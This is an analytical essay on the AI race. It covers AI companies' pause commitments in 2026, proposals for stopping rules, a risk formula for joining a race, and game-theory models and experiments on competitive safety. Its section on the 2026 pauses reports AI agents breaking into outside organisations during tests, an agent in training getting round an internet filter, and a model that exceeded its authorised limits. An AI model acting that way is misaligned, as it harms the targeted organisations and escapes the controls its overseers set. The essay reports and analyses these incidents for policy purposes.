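Both sides seem to be right about what they describe. The written policy had an exception for when rivals didn't cooperate, but some of the people who worked under it told outsiders to rely on it as if there were no exception. The exception is also very large, because it covers the case in which keeping a promise to pause requires a sacrifice. OpenAI had given itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it said that it might adjust its safety requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

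Anthropic's reason for the change is the "better us first" argument applied to its own promise to pause, and it is hard to see how that argument could ever justify stopping. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if Anthropic stays at the frontier and 15 per cent if it leaves. The argument implies that it should stay. If the figures rise to 60 and 65 per cent, the argument still implies that it should stay, although nobody sane would want the project to continue. Comparing the builder with its rival takes no account of how dangerous the whole race has become. To justify stopping, Anthropic would have to add that its doing so might persuade others to stop, and then a promise to pause has some value even if nobody matches it in advance.

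Anthropic's promise to pause also requires a significant lead. If a typical lead of about seven weeks isn't significant, that requirement has hardly ever been met. The company has continued to revise the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, still includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

### The pauses of 2026

In the months after Anthropic gave up its pause commitment, both companies stopped some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run had stayed on hold until 28 August.

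Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

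OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round the filter meant to keep it off the internet and put questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI ended that run and paused all other tool-based training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

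| Company | What stopped | For how long | Rivals at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment | Two weeks in August | xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
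| OpenAI | Training and testing with tools for its most capable models | From late September, until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November |

Some of these pauses overlapped, but each company was dealing with its own accidents, and no rival stopped because another had. This makes the pauses better evidence of good faith, since OpenAI gave up an autumn release it could have sold. They also count against the claim that a company can't stop alone without falling behind, because OpenAI paused in August and still took first place on Epoch's index in September. But two weeks is much shorter than a typical lead, so this doesn't show how far a six-month pause would set a company back.

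The pauses resembled an airline grounding its planes to repair a fault, so none of them tested whether a company would stop because the case for building had failed. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its safeguards, and it judged that itself. GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale about seven weeks after the news that its predecessor was too unreliable to release. That may have been enough time to correct the fault, but outsiders have mainly OpenAI's own safety report to judge by.

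### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

On 12 September Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) lists its three proposals: that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for other companies. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". A few days later Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, although he said that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

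The essay alone didn't stop Anthropic, which released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The releases weren't quite hypocritical, because Amodei had asked companies to slow down together and had promised only to admit the evaluators. They followed from Anthropic's reasoning in February that a pause made sense only if other companies matched it. The essay was an attempt to get them to do so.

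The attempt depended on the government, partly because of the competition law that Altman had raised. Trump said in late September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On September 29 he and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. None of those measures limits how fast a company may go. By late November the companies had apparently not agreed on any common slowdown. If every company waits for the rest of the industry, as thezvi expects Anthropic to, none of them will slow down, even if they all sincerely want to.

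### Staff who leave

Employees who think an AI company should stop may quit if it doesn't. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September, left before his shares had vested, according to NDTV, so he gave up shares as well as his salary. Nothing suggests that his departure delayed any of the company's models.

Rotblat's departure didn't delay the bomb either, and because he had to keep quiet about his reasons, it couldn't influence anyone else. In 1949 Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled them. Daniel Ellsberg, the missile-gap analyst, believed that the only person to leave the programme over the hydrogen bomb was his father, who designed factories and kept his reason secret for years.

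AI companies have had their own way of keeping people quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report OpenAI dropped the condition, and he kept his shares. Former employees can now speak more freely, and some who had recently left AI companies gave evidence to the New York City Council in October 2026. Outsiders who hear about a resignation can at least learn from it that someone inside thinks a condition for stopping has been met.

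### What a stopping rule needs

No rule made the Manhattan Project's work depend on Germany, so continuing it broke no rule. Suppose Roosevelt had written in December 1942 that if investigators found no large German plant by the end of 1944, work would stop until the president made a new decision about whether to continue. He or Truman might well have continued because of Japan, but someone would have had to say so and explain what the bomb was now for, months before the target committee met.

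A usable rule must define its trigger in terms that even someone who dislikes the result would accept. "Close to AGI" is too vague, and so is "a significant lead" unless the company specifies the number of months. A better trigger would be that an agent exceeds its authorised limits twice in a set series of tests, or that the best Chinese model is more than a year behind. The trigger should also follow from the company's reason for building. A company that builds because of China needs a trigger about China, and a company that builds to do safety research needs one about whether the research is succeeding.

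Someone other than the builder has to decide whether the trigger has been met. Groves controlled the news about Germany, and OpenAI judged its own repairs. President Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme in 1969 partly because he didn't run it, while the large Soviet programme had officials and factories with a stake in its growth. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could make that decision for AI if they had the power to halt work as well as report on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gave up the pause but also provides for external review of the company's risk reports, and those reviewers might be able to fill the same role.

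The law Amodei has proposed would give the judge the power to block releases, with safeguards against political favouritism, but it is about deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and the agent that got round the internet filter was still in training, so blocking a release would have stopped neither. A rule for systems this capable also has to cover training and internal use.

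The rule also needs a review date, because if it depends on somebody noticing a change, it may never be applied. Compton's committee proposed a review after six months, and a similar interval would suit the AI industry, whose best models are out of date by then. The default if nobody can agree at the review also matters. Roosevelt's instruction of October 1941 had a good default, since Bush could not go on to production without asking again. By 1945 the default was reversed, and anyone who wanted to stop had to persuade Groves. An AI company could return to Roosevelt's version by promising not to begin training its next model after a stated date unless an outside body has agreed in writing that the reasons for building it still hold.

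## Weighing the choice with models, experiments and numbers

If an outside body had to agree in writing that the reasons for building still held, it would need a way to combine them. A company may have a real rival and be more careful than that rival, yet still make a disaster more likely by joining the race, because it might lose anyway or its arrival might make everyone else hurry. A short calculation shows how large the company's advantages must be for joining to reduce the risk.

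### When does joining lower the risk?

Suppose a careful group is deciding whether to start an AI company and cares only about the chance of a disaster. Five numbers matter:

- *g*, the chance that a rival exists and will build the technology if the group stays out
- *p*, the chance that the group beats this rival if it joins
- *r*, the risk of disaster if the rival builds first
- *s*, the risk of disaster if the group builds first
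- *d*, the risk that the group adds by speeding everyone up

Assume also that if there is no rival and the group stays out, nobody builds. The risk of disaster is then:

| | A rival exists (chance *g*) | No rival exists (chance 1 − *g*) |
|---|---|---|
| The group stays out | *r* | 0 |
| The group joins | *p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*r* + *d* | *s* + *d* |

The overall risk is *g·r* if the group stays out. If it joins, the risk is *g*·(*p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*r*) + (1 − *g*)·*s* + *d*. Joining is safer if this second amount is smaller than the first. When one multiplies it out, *g·r* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

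*g·p*·(*r* − *s*) > (1 − *g*)·*s* + *d*.

The left side is the benefit of joining, which is the chance that the group has a rival and beats it, multiplied by how much safer the group is than the rival. The right side covers two dangers of joining, one from building something that nobody else would have built and one from the extra speed.

In an invented example, the rival would cause a disaster 20 per cent of the time if it won, the group would do so 12 per cent of the time, and the group has a 0.3 chance of winning. If the rival certainly exists, the risk is 20 per cent if the group stays out and 17.6 per cent plus *d*, the risk added by extra speed, if it joins. Joining therefore lowers the risk only if *d* is less than 2.4 percentage points. The group is 40 per cent less dangerous than its rival, but joining lowers the total risk by only about an eighth, before *d* is added, because the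 group usually loses.

Now suppose the group adds no speed by joining, but the rival might not exist. The benefit is then 2.4 points times *g*, and the harm is 12 points times (1 − *g*). They are equal when *g* is 12/14.4, or about 0.83, so the case for joining fails if the group is less than about 83 per cent sure that the rival exists. The harm from extra speed adds to the harm from being wrong about the rival. If the group is 90 per cent sure, the extra speed must add less than about one point for joining to be worthwhile.

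| Figures | Most that *d* can be if the rival is certain | Least that *g* can be if *d* is zero |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.4 points | 0.83 |
| The group is certain to win | 8 points | 0.60 |
| The group wins one time in ten | 0.8 points | 0.94 |
| The group's own risk is 6% | 4.2 points | 0.59 |
| The group's own risk is 18% | 0.6 points | 0.97 |

If the rival certainly exists, halving the group's own risk gives it only about half as much room for extra speed as making it certain to win. If the rival's existence is doubtful and *d* is zero, the two changes help about equally, because a safer group also does less harm if there turns out to be no rival.

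The formula also shows that the more doubtful the rival is, the more dangerous it must be for joining to lower the risk. If the group is certain to win and adds no speed, *r* has to be more than *s* divided by *g*. At the 9 per cent that an analyst might have given a hidden German bomb programme in 1944, the rival would have to be more than eleven times as dangerous as the builder. Some people would have said that about Hitler, but hardly anyone says it about a rival company such as Google.

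### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only one kind of disaster, but a group might reduce the chance of one kind, such as a misaligned system that kills everyone, while raising the chance of another, such as a dictatorship that lasts for centuries. The formula also leaves out the benefits of AI, which OpenAI now gives as a main reason to build it. Nor does it account for Bernard Williams's objection that some work is wrong for a person to do even when a worse person would otherwise do it.

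The formula also assumes that the race ends when somebody wins. If a lead lasts about seven weeks, the rival will soon build a similar system. Suppose that system still carries a 20 per cent risk, independent of the group's 12 per cent. The chance that at least one of the two systems causes a disaster is then 1 − 0.88 × 0.80, or about 30 per cent. The group has therefore made things worse by winning, unless it uses its lead to make the rival's system safer or to stop it.

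The calculation also leaves out the group's influence on its rival, which is a reason to join. Anthropic claims that it makes other companies more careful, which would lower the rival's risk, *r*, even when Anthropic loses. If the group has a 0.3 chance of winning, each point it takes off *r* lowers the overall risk by a further 0.7 points. This influence could easily matter more than winning, and it is roughly what Anthropic says it is aiming for.

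The five numbers also depend on one another. A group that wants a better chance of winning can skip some of its safety work, which raises both *p* and *s*. The group also estimates all five numbers itself, even though it would like to build. Suppose joining would do harm, and each of five groups independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. The chance that at least one of them joins is then 67 per cent. When any group can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

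### More teams, more enmity, more information

Formal models of AI races are mostly meant to explain *s* and *d* by showing how careful competitors choose to be when caution slows them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the earliest. In this model, each of *n* teams receives a random capability between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

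Every team has the same enmity, *e*, towards the others. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s·e* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when every team's safety is *μ*/(*e·n*), capped at 1.

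Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting *μ* to 1 in their formulas gives these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

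The percentages aren't forecasts, since *μ* and *e* have no agreed values, but the pattern is useful. More enmity raises the risk, and so do more teams, except when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case extra teams help slightly, because the winner is more likely to be a very capable team that didn't need to cut corners.

The result about enmity is a problem for "better us first". A company that tells its staff and its government that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe raises *e*, and in this model everyone then takes fewer precautions. The company may be right about the rival, but it should weigh this effect when deciding whether to make the argument.

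The result about information concerns how capable rivals are, not whether they exist, so it need not conflict with the advice to find out more about them. A team that learned it had no rivals would have no reason to cut safety. Nothing in the model therefore implies that the Allies should have avoided learning in 1942 that Germany had given up.

In later models, too, competition makes builders hurry. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects to be worse off as a result.

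In the illustrative figures of Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three racing companies get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, and a common rule on research spending would stretch it to 69 months. These figures compare racing with coordinating, so they don't show how much slower two companies would be than three, which *d* requires. Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings at once, because none could get ahead. OpenAI's founders promised something closer to this in 2015 than any frontier company practises now.

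### A race that both sides would rather avoid

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the prisoner's dilemma, which people often use to describe the AI race, is the wrong model for superintelligence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. The paper assumes, as supporters of a race already do, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and want above all to survive.

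The same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because a state has to get past three dangers to win. First, a rival that would be left defenceless has a reason to attack the state's data centres before the project is finished. Second, an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat its owner's army if the owner lost control of it. Third, even if the owner kept control, the few people in charge would gain so much power at home that democracy might not survive.

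Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two sides face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers that neither races and will race only if it expects the other to. Suppose, with invented figures, that mutual restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone is worth 3, both racing is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. A state should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Inspections can therefore be enough to prevent a race, because each side only needs to know that the other isn't cheating. This reassurance wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing even if the other holds back.

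This argument works against someone who believes AI will provide a decisive military advantage. Someone who thinks AI will spread gradually through the economy can reject the argument, but then has less reason to race. The argument is also about states, and an AI company can't offer China an inspection treaty, although it can lobby for one.

### Does a bigger catastrophe stop a race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that competitors won't hold back however bad the possible disaster is, though many people expect them to. In its model, the players are already in a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster hurts them equally whoever causes it.

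In a simplified example, whoever deploys first has an 80 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each side loses 1,000. The other player gets no prize but faces the same risk. A player who deploys first therefore expects 80 − 200, or −120, while a player who waits as the other deploys expects −200. Deploying is better by 80, even if the loss in a disaster is a million, because the player faces the same expected loss either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and he finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. He also expects that smaller disasters along the way won't deter anyone, since the prize is still there afterwards.

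The disaster cancels out in this example only because it is equally likely whoever goes first. This means *r* equals *s* in the formula above. The players in the suicide region are racing for the prize, and a builder that wanted only to prevent a disaster would gain nothing by joining them.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research, at least in every stable outcome of the kind Fudenberg and Koh mainly study. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what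 each firm expects the other to do. The firms care only about profit, so restraint in this model doesn't require good intentions.

The two models differ mainly in what a player expects to happen if it waits. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway and takes everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's, each firm can observe and respond to the other, and a firm that pauses still earns money from the AI it has. The AI industry currently looks more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, since several companies sell good models and watch one another closely. But a company that expects recursive self-improvement to give it a decisive advantage should expect the situation Tan describes.

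Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals was dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once. When firms choose repeatedly, each can slow down on the condition that the other does, but only if it can see what the other is doing.

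In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state can either race, with a 15 per cent risk of disaster if it wins, or pause, with no risk. The answer depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain everyone is about what success takes, and how bad a disaster would be. They measure the harm from a disaster relative to the benefit of winning safely, which they set at 1.

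The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states:

| Assumptions | Racing is the only stable outcome if a disaster costs less than | A state should pause even if its rival races if a disaster costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps some benefit, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

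Between the two figures, the states are in a trust dilemma. If one state is ahead, it may pause while the weaker state races, because the weaker state has more to gain by cutting corners.

Most people would say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning an AI race is good. On the figures in the table, a government that agreed and accepted the 15 per cent risk should stop at once, whatever China or America does. No government has stopped, perhaps because officials don't believe the 15 per cent figure. But the model also makes pausing unusually attractive by assuming that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. A real moratorium might delay the benefits for both states by decades. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists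 agree that it is safe, though anyone can check the algebra.

### Do the models include a safer entrant?

Nobody appears to have designed these models to test "better us first", which is about a newcomer that is more careful than the others. Armstrong and colleagues let teams differ only in capability, giving them all the same enmity and the same way of choosing their safety. When teams know their own capability, the most capable team is also the safest, because it can take more precautions and still win. Roussel and colleagues assign the same 15 per cent risk to any state that races and wins. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come closest, remarking that "cautious public entry" can improve matters in some conditions. But this gives little support to a private company, which has investors to repay, as a public project would not.

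One can extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues by hand to include a careful newcomer. With *μ* again at 1, two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of anyone's capability each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. If a third team joins and insists on complete safety, and the other two don't react, it wins only about 4 per cent of the time because its precautions slow it down, and the risk falls to about 48 per cent. If the other two react by lowering their safety below about 0.48, the newcomer's entry raises the risk above 50 per cent.

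This exercise is crude, and a less strict newcomer would win more often. But it shows why one can't simply assume good values for both *p* and *s*. A more careful newcomer wins less often unless it is also more capable than the others. A company that makes the argument therefore has to explain why it will be better at AI as well as more careful.

### An experiment on falling behind

A model shows what follows from its assumptions, but people may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play an AI race online in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending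 after each further round, so the average length was nine rounds.

| Own choice | Payoff if the opponent chose Safe | Payoff if the opponent chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The participant who got further won a prize of 100 units, and the two split it if they tied. But winners, including those who tied, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the participant had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 per cent risk.

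The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People didn't choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Nor did their general attitude to risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, predict what they did. (The researchers added the 10 per cent group later.)

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. In their fullest analysis, when a participant was level in the race and had just played Safe, her odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if her opponent had just chosen Unsafe. A 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe would rise to about 65 per cent.

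The effect in the paper's title is weaker and less reliable than the response to the opponent's last move. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a participant was behind raised her odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 57 per cent. That result only just reached statistical significance, with a *p*-value of 0.048, and it was not significant when the researchers left out what people had done in the first round. The effect also seems to reverse for participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, since they were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead.

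### What a laboratory race can show

The rules of the game explain much of this behaviour. Against someone who chooses Safe for nine rounds, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent group, that choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so its expected payoff is about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout. In the 60 per cent group, its expected payoff is about 103. This small difference may be why people behaved alike in both groups.

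A participant who expected to lose had even less reason to be careful. Only winners could suffer setbacks, so choosing Unsafe earned her an extra 1.4 units a round and risked nothing unless she caught up. But an AI company that is behind can still cause harm with its model, including to people who have nothing to do with the company. In the experiment, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model in which players also choose between safe and unsafe development, the risk falls on the player who takes it. The experiment therefore can't show how people behave when they are gambling with everyone's lives. They might be more or less careful than they are with their own winnings.

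The experiment's participants, about 44 per cent of them from South Africa and 11 per cent from Poland, played for a few minutes. Companies have investors, regulators, a reputation and staff who can resign, and their leaders have spent years thinking about the decision. None of the participants could decline to join the race, so the experiment doesn't test the choice that "better us first" is about.

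The experiment does show that unsafe behaviour can spread without anyone being naturally reckless. If people match what their opponent has just done, choosing careful people to run a company protects less than one might hope, because their conduct will partly depend on the least careful competitor. The finding also offers some support for Anthropic's hope of a race to be safest, since participants tended to answer a Safe move with a Safe one. But the researchers warn that these are associations, and that each choice depended on everything that had happened earlier in the game.

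In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), who include both of the original researchers, had seven versions of language models play the same game. They also extended the race to as many as five companies. Before interpreting any choices, the team checked whether the models understood the game. The models could often recite the rules but were much worse at keeping track of the race or working out expected payoffs. Some models played differently when the team supplied the correct arithmetic or changed only the labels for the two choices.

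The models had no common strategy. Two of them could choose Unsafe about equally often overall but respond quite differently to an opponent's move or to falling behind. Adding more companies had no consistent effect. Pham and colleagues don't treat the models as substitutes for people, and nothing in their results supports doing so. The results neither confirm nor refute the claim that falling behind makes competitors reckless.

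### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue on philosophical grounds that racing to build AGI is against a country's own interests, even granting most of what supporters of a race believe. They assume at first that AGI could be built soon, that it would give its owner a decisive advantage, that it matters greatly who the owner is, and that a rival is racing or will race.

Their main reason is that alignment would solve only one of several problems. They list five kinds of catastrophe: a takeover by misaligned AI, the misuse of aligned AI, a war to stop somebody from getting AI, a series of disruptions that add up to a collapse, and a gradual, unintended transfer of power to AI. A country that wins the race and aligns its AI has dealt with only the first. Laws and treaties have to deal with much of the rest, and faster AI doesn't speed up parliaments or negotiations much.

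They also think that racing makes safety research less useful. Much of that research tests whether a model is dangerous, and the results are of little use if stopping would put the developer too far behind its competitors. Racing also leaves less time for the research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 4 to a country, mutual restraint 3, both racing 2, and holding back alone 0. Because of the dangers, they lower the value of both racing from 2 to 1. Racing is still the better choice, since a country whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their argument therefore also depends on their claim that a country's choice affects what its rival does. On these figures, restraint is better if racing makes the rival more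 likely to race by more than about 33 percentage points. They warn that only the order of the figures matters, so the exact threshold means little, but the calculation shows that the two sides disagree about how much a country's choice affects its rival's.

The best defence of racing is therefore that the rival won't respond to restraint. If China will build superintelligence whatever America does, American restraint only lets China win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a well-known version of this argument in 2024. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a later essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes him on the hope of an international safety treaty: "This seems fanciful to me." The argument has a precedent in the Soviet Union, which expanded its biological weapons programme after Nixon gave up America's.

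A supporter of racing can add that a country can only be careful if it has a lead. A country that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety and still be first, but one that is level with its rival would fall behind if it spent even a week. The model of Roussel and colleagues supports this up to a point, since a state that is far enough ahead has room to pause even when its rival won't. Some safety research also depends on having the most capable models. So one can accept that racing is very dangerous and still think it better than losing.

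Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they doubt that any real opponent is certain to, and they point out that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, a race between two countries could be worse for each than holding back while the other races, and racing wouldn't be justified even against a rival who was certain to race. The reply about leads also works only if the leader eventually uses its lead to improve safety. In a related paper, Rendall and colleagues add that at most one side can win, and nothing guarantees that it will be the United States.

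The reply is strongest for a country that has a real lead and has tried and failed to negotiate. It is much weaker for a single company, because if that company stopped, other American companies would still be ahead of China's. A company can also object that the case against racing doesn't apply to it, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly to reach AGI first. But in the formula, *d* depends on how much the company speeds up its competitors, whatever its reasons for building.
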